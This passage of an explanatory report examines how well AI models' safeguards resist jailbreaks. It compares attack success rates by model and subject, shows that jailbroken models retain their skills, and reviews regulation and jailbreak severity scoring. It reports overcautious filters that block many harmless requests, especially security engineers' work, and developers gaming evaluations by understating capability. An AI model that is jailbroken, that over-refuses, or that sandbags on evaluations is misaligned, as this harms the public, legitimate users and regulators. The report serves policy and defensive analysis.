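| Iterative search | Fable 5 | 52% | 9.7% | 5.0% |
| Iterative search | Fable 5.1 | 72% | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | Opus 4.8 | 98% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Persuasion | Fable 5 | 61% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Persuasion | Fable 5.1 | 80% | 9.5% | 7.6% |

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 against iterative search almost entirely because it replied less often. Persuasion succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, and most of that increase came from weaker resistance rather than more frequent replies. If Fable 5.1 had replied as rarely as Fable 5 did, persuasion would still have succeeded about 5.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Fable 5.

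Replying less often still protects against misuse, since every request in the study was harmful. Its value depends on how many harmless requests the model also turns away, which Franco didn't measure. According to the security company F5, Anthropic has acknowledged that a filter it added to Fable 5 in July 2026 also catches some legitimate coding requests.

The size of the reversal is uncertain. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacking model than he used on the other two, which may have raised the figures for Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker can't explain everything, though, because on child-safety requests iterative search succeeded only about half as often with Fable 5.1 as with Fable 5. The comparison with Opus 4.8 also depends on how many judges must count an attack as a success. If one or two are enough, Opus 4.8 comes out worst. Fable 5 comes out best under every voting rule.

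The reversal also varied by subject. On cyber requests, the success rate across both attacks fell from 9.2% on Opus 4.8 to 0.3% on Fable 5 and rose only to 1.2% on Fable 5.1. On requests about psychological manipulation, it reached 45.6% on Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any subject and model in the study. A company that wants to know whether an upgrade is safe therefore has to test it on the kinds of misuse it is worried about. Developers can look for such reversals before release, and OpenAI says it checks new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

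### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak may get a model to answer but make the answer worse. Many jailbreaks disguise the request, and a weak model can lose track of the question while working through the disguise, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with many of Wei and colleagues' requests.

More capable models have largely lost the accidental protection that came from jailbreaks making a model's answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using science questions, mostly about biology, as a stand-in for harmful ones. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Under the automated attack that AISI introduced in February, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2%.

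Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out as an agent. Jailbreaks may therefore still hinder complicated projects. But according to Penligent, the jailbreaks AISI found for GPT-5.6 supported long cyber tasks with no apparent loss of skill. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

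A model that takes more time and money to jailbreak does not necessarily leave attackers worse off. If a new model takes twice as long to jailbreak but gives much more useful help afterwards, the attacker may be better off than with the old one.

### Does investment decide the outcome?

AISI thinks protection depends mostly on developers' effort. Davies has seen only a slight trend toward smarter models refusing harmful requests by themselves. That trend is the weak correlation from the agent competition, and it is nothing close to a 40-fold improvement. When he began this work, some people expected smarter models to understand a situation well enough to refuse such requests unaided.

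The best evidence for this view comes from comparisons within a single model. A model's general capability is the same whichever subject an attacker asks about, so it can't explain why AISI needed five hours to break the safeguards for biology and ten minutes for other subjects, or why Grok improved only in biology. Some of the difference may be because biology is easier to restrict, but developers have also put more work into restricting it.

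Comparisons between companies fit the same explanation but are weaker evidence. Timm and colleagues attribute the best safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. For GPT-5.6 alone, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search for universal jailbreaks. But these two companies also make the models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, so comparing four companies can't separate the effect of their spending from that of their models' capability.

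The best argument that capability also matters comes from reasoning. In Young's study, attacks succeeded 97% of the time against Kimi K2 and 42% of the time against Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same architecture and size. In Cisco's tests, the success rate of multi-turn attacks against Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower when its reasoning mode was on. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave was fairly pessimistic about defences until recently, and the rise of reasoning helped change his mind.

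However, Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning hardly changed how often open models refused harmful requests. Reasoning may help most when a developer has trained the model to use it to recognise attacks, which would reconcile these results. If so, greater capability would make each dollar spent on safeguards more effective but would provide little protection without that spending.

Davies says that each time defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. He expects this to continue wherever determined people are trying to break the safeguards.

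Researchers usually infer how much a developer invested in safeguards from how well they hold up, so the claim that investment makes safeguards stronger is hard to disprove. A better test would compare what several developers spent on safeguards for each subject with the time and money outsiders needed to break them. OpenAI's figure for processor hours is a start, but it covers only part of the company's work on one model.

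## How research and policy could track both

Separate scores for capability and robustness don't tell anyone how much robustness is enough. That depends on how many attacks a system faces, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{severity}$$

Only the success rate measures robustness, and greater capability can raise the other two.

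### How much robustness a capability requires

Suppose fraudsters send the shop's agent 1,000 doctored receipts a year. If 5% of them work and each success costs the shop €20, the shop loses €1,000 a year. It then buys a better agent that accepts only 0.5% of doctored receipts. But thousands of other shops have bought the same agent, so fraudsters now find it worthwhile to write software to attack it, and they send the shop 20,000 doctored receipts a year. The success rate has fallen tenfold but attempts have grown twentyfold, so successful attacks double from 50 to 100 a year, and the shop loses €2,000.

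If the shop also trusts the better agent with larger refunds, and the average loss rises to €200, it loses €20,000 a year. To get back to €1,000, it needs a success rate of

$$\frac{\text{tolerable harm}}{\text{attempts} \times \text{severity}} = \frac{1{,}000}{20{,}000 \times 200} = 0.025\%$$

That is one receipt in 4,000, a rate 200 times lower than the old agent's. The shop can also reduce its losses without a more robust agent, for example by capping refunds or having a person approve large ones. Some fraudsters may also give up on a well-defended agent, which would lower the number of attempts.

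The formula is harder to apply to misuse. One universal jailbreak can work for thousands of requests, so attempts aren't independent. The harm from a success ranges from nothing to a catastrophe, and the average depends mostly on rare cases with little data. Severity also has to measure only *additional* harm, since an attacker who could have got the same help elsewhere has gained nothing.

Even so, the formula shows which data are missing. Capability scores are public for nearly every leading model, and developers publish some attack success rates, but they rarely publish how many real attacks they see or how many succeed.

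### The adaptation buffer

When a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, the developer can control who uses it. Competitors then reproduce it, the price falls, and eventually somebody releases a model with similar skills that anyone can download and run without safeguards. In 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner called the time between the first appearance and that release the *adaptation buffer*. Defenders can use it to fix vulnerable software, train staff or prepare for new kinds of fraud.

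AISI found that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cyber skills, which makes the buffer about half a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a similar figure. The gap is smaller for general capability, where Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones.

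Suppose a new model can find a certain flaw in software, and organisations fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. More than a third of the systems are still vulnerable after three months, and about a tenth after six and a half months.

The buffer may end before an open-weight model catches up, because attackers can use a closed model with similar skills if its safeguards are weak. FAR.AI found that the cost of jailbreaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold. On the other hand, a downloadable model can be expensive to run, and some attackers won't have the hardware.

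Safeguards on a closed model therefore have to hold for about as long as the buffer lasts. Making them hold for ten years would add little protection against a capability that will be freely available in six months. But each new model may bring new capabilities and start another buffer, so developers have to keep improving their safeguards. A buffer of a few months is also much less useful against biological misuse, because a country may need years to develop and stockpile vaccines, while a software company can issue a patch in days.

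Developers can give defenders more time by letting them use a model first. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The public got Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards.

### Judging research by the balance it changes

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed judging safety research by its effect on the balance between safety and general capability. They worried that work done in the name of safety often speeds up AI as a whole. A method that makes models slightly safer but much more capable may bring dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time to prepare. They asked researchers to keep such side effects small, and drew up a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their papers. Its questions cover how the work improves safety more than general capabilities,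 whether it advances skills such as reasoning and planning, and how it could hasten the risks it is meant to reduce.

Applying this idea requires an estimate of how much a gain in capability would have improved safety on its own. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time against leading models, and past models suggest that every 3 points on Epoch AI's index lower this rate by one percentage point. A training method that adds 3 points and lowers the rate to 10% has improved robustness more than expected, since the capability gain alone would predict a rate of 19%. A method that adds 9 points and lowers the rate to 17% has made the model more capable, but no more robust than expected. The capabilities correlation in *Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks later helped to write, is one way to identify properties that capability alone is unlikely to improve.

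One objection is that the most useful safety work often raises capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly out of safety research. Developers use it to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but it also helped turn language models into products that people wanted to use. A strict reading of the proposal would have counted heavily against the technique. Whether the world would be safer without it depends on what developers would have done instead, which nobody can measure.

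Another objection is that robustness and capability may not be separable. A self-driving car's ability to handle unusual roads, for example, could count as both. An agent that stops making random mistakes becomes more consistent and more accurate. The proposal works better for resistance to prompt injection, which developers can improve through training that does little for general skill.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's test is therefore more useful for choosing between projects than for ruling them out. If two projects would reduce successful attacks equally, a funder worried about the pace of AI has reason to prefer the one that adds less capability. It would make little sense to reject a method that greatly improves robustness just because it also makes models slightly better at mathematics.

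### What existing rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act treats robustness as a duty separate from accuracy. The duty covers "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring, education, migration and biometrics, so it probably doesn't cover the shop's refund agent. The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from interacting with people or other systems. A separate paragraph requires resilience to outsiders who try to exploit the systems' weaknesses, including through crafted inputs and tampering with training data.

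Article 15 of the EU AI Act distinguishes accidental failures from attacks, as researchers do. It sets no numerical thresholds but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, and Article 13 requires them to state the level of robustness they have tested as well. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and hope that technical standards will bring the legal terms closer to those used in machine-learning research.

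Those standards are late, and the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to explain how companies can comply.

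Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have different duties, including adversarial testing under Article 55. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), published by the European Commission, says that appropriate measures will often require developers to adopt at least the state of the art, and that they should keep checking whether their safeguards work. It also calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, given how the developer releases the model. The release method matters for open-weight models because their users can remove the safeguards.

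*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a US executive order of 2 June 2026, deals almost entirely with capability. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber skills and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not address how well a model's safeguards must resist attack, and it rules out any mandatory licence.

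State law goes further. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a model has potentially catastrophic capabilities, what they do to reduce the risk, and how they use outsiders to check that these measures work. It lets developers set their own thresholds. It also requires reports of critical safety incidents, but a universal jailbreak would not normally count as one if a tester found it before anyone used it to cause harm. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. These state rules may not last. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal that Congress write these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law, then bar the states from making their own.

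SB 53 builds on what developers were already doing. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk before the company could release it. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. These frameworks come closest to applying the arithmetic above, since they require more robustness as severity rises. But they define the capability thresholds more precisely than the level of protection, and the developer usually decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

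### A floor for safeguards and thresholds for agents

In FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard, Timm and colleagues require that no known or easily discovered version of a set of common jailbreaks reliably gets a model to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Applying the standard doesn't require estimates of attempts or severity. Developers can meet the requirement with publicly described defences that several of their competitors already use.

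*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models and subjects need closer testing. A model that fails the standard has weaknesses its developer could have fixed, but one that passes may still be easy to break, because version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to their target.

The main weakness of this approach is that it judges each model against its competitors, not by the harm it could do. The EU code's reference to the state of the art has the same limitation. Every model could pass even if all developers' defences were inadequate against a new capability, while failing would matter little for a model with no dangerous knowledge. The standard is a good first test, but a more capable model also needs a stricter one.

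For situations where no one is attacking an agent, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes thresholds that depend on the agent's job. An agent that handles customers' money would need higher scores for consistency and safety than an internal research assistant. Requirements would also be stricter for an agent that acts alone than for one whose work a person approves first. Princeton addressed the response to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

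The submission recommends that organisations run each test several times, vary the wording and conditions, and test again after updates, because the Princeton study found that newer agents aren't always more reliable. When ten journalists asked New York City's official chatbot the same question in 2024, they got different, incorrect answers, which shows why one run isn't enough.

The submission sets no thresholds but points to IEC 61508, an industrial standard that ties the permitted rate of dangerous failures to their consequences. Each of the standard's four levels allows about a tenth as many dangerous failures as the one below. A regulator could set similar levels for agents, with one for answering questions, a stricter one for issuing small refunds and a much stricter one for running a power station.

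High thresholds would be hard to verify before release because verification takes so many attempts without a failure. The Princeton group also wants an incident reporting system like the one pilots and air traffic controllers use to report mistakes. Such reports could supply evidence from real use that no affordable test can provide. They would also help fill in the missing data on attempts and severity if companies reported near misses as well as disasters.

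### The restrictions on Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the executive order, the US government restricted a model because of a jailbreak, though it had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could access Fable or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

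According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

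People disagree about whether this was dangerous. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the adaptation buffer for this skill had already ended. This conclusion clearly served Anthropic's interests, but it had some outside support. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and said that the prompts supported defensive work.

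The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). An official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes a critic who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

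Even the test results could be read in different ways. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But CNAS, citing the model's own documentation, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, but readers had to decide for themselves how many kinds would be enough.

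The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity, and that the government could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not. Anthropic also added a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. By then OpenAI, too, had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

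### Scoring a jailbreak

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, on which it had worked with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares it to the system that security teams use to rate software flaws. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. CNAS had proposed its own criteria a few days earlier:

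| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How much dangerous help does the jailbreak give? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| On how many kinds of request does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it still work in long agentic tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth |

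Anthropic's draft adds the scores for its four criteria to set a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. Adding makes sense if each score is roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. The scale then works somewhat like the formula for expected harm. Capability gain represents severity, and the other three criteria affect how many attacks people attempt and how many succeed.

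A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before any tool could find it, would have been severe, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon findings is right, they would presumably score 0 too.

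Measuring severity against existing tools makes sense for a single incident, since blocking one model achieves little if ten others give the same help. But it could weaken safeguards across the industry. If two equally capable models are both easy to jailbreak, each developer can point to the other's model and call its own jailbreak harmless. A fairer baseline might exclude help that is available only by jailbreaking another developer's model.

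The scale also doesn't specify who should do the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and choose a proportionate response, from a patch to a suspension of public access. Such testing would have been especially useful in June, when one competitor supplied the evidence and another supplied the rebuttal.

### Gamed scores, refused requests and the cost of compliance

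Once a company needs a good score to sell a model, it has a reason to improve the score without improving the model. It can train against the published attacks, or it can test the model in a way that understates its skills if passing a capability threshold would trigger stricter rules. FAR.AI keeps some of its attacks secret to make training to the test harder. The US government has classified its benchmark of cyber skills, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the government doesn't plan to publish the framework for evaluating models either.

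Secrecy prevents some gaming, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes like the one outside readers found in the Princeton study's formula. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the methods and results, keep the specific attacks secret, and pay independent testers to devise new ones for each model.

Strict requirements also encourage developers to block too many requests. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the filter it added after the Amazon report blocked even more of them. To reduce the effect on users, Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

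Even an accurate filter will mostly stop honest people if attacks are rare. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. It will block about 100 harmless requests for each malicious one.

In cybersecurity, some of those honest users are the people the safeguards are meant to help. Moussouris and others signed an open letter asking the government to lift the June controls, arguing that defenders need the best tools to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Refusing their requests wastes part of the adaptation buffer. Any robustness requirement should therefore also limit how many harmless requests the system may refuse. That refusal rate should be measured on the work of people such as security engineers and biologists as well as on everyday questions.

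Safeguards also cost money. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, and a start-up could hardly do the same. Lawmakers have tried to protect smaller companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the new EU regulation simplifies paperwork for small and medium-sized firms.

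Exempting a small company from paperwork does little harm, but exempting a highly capable model from robustness requirements could do a lot, because attackers look for the least robust model that can do what they need. Shared filters and publicly funded testing would make the same requirements cheaper to meet. According to FAR.AI, the necessary defences are already public, which also helps, though companies still have to pay to run them.

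### Models that no rule reaches

Safeguard requirements can do little about a model that people have already downloaded. Removing dangerous material from the training data helps only if developers choose to do it or their own government requires it. The US framework is voluntary, and a foreign developer that doesn't want early access to American partners has little reason to take part.

Stricter rules for closed models could push some users towards open ones. If Fable 5 keeps blocking a security engineer's legitimate requests, the engineer may switch to a downloadable model that blocks nothing. This is a reason to keep refusals precise, but it doesn't justify abandoning safeguards on closed models, which usually gain new capabilities first.

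Once the buffer has ended and anyone can run a capable model without safeguards, nearly every request for harmful help will get an answer. Defenders can then reduce the harm only by protecting the systems that attackers target, so that attacks fail more often or do less damage. The June executive order includes some of this work. It sets up a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and it tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. OpenAI's proposal to Congress also includes a national plan for resilience in cybersecurity and biodefence.
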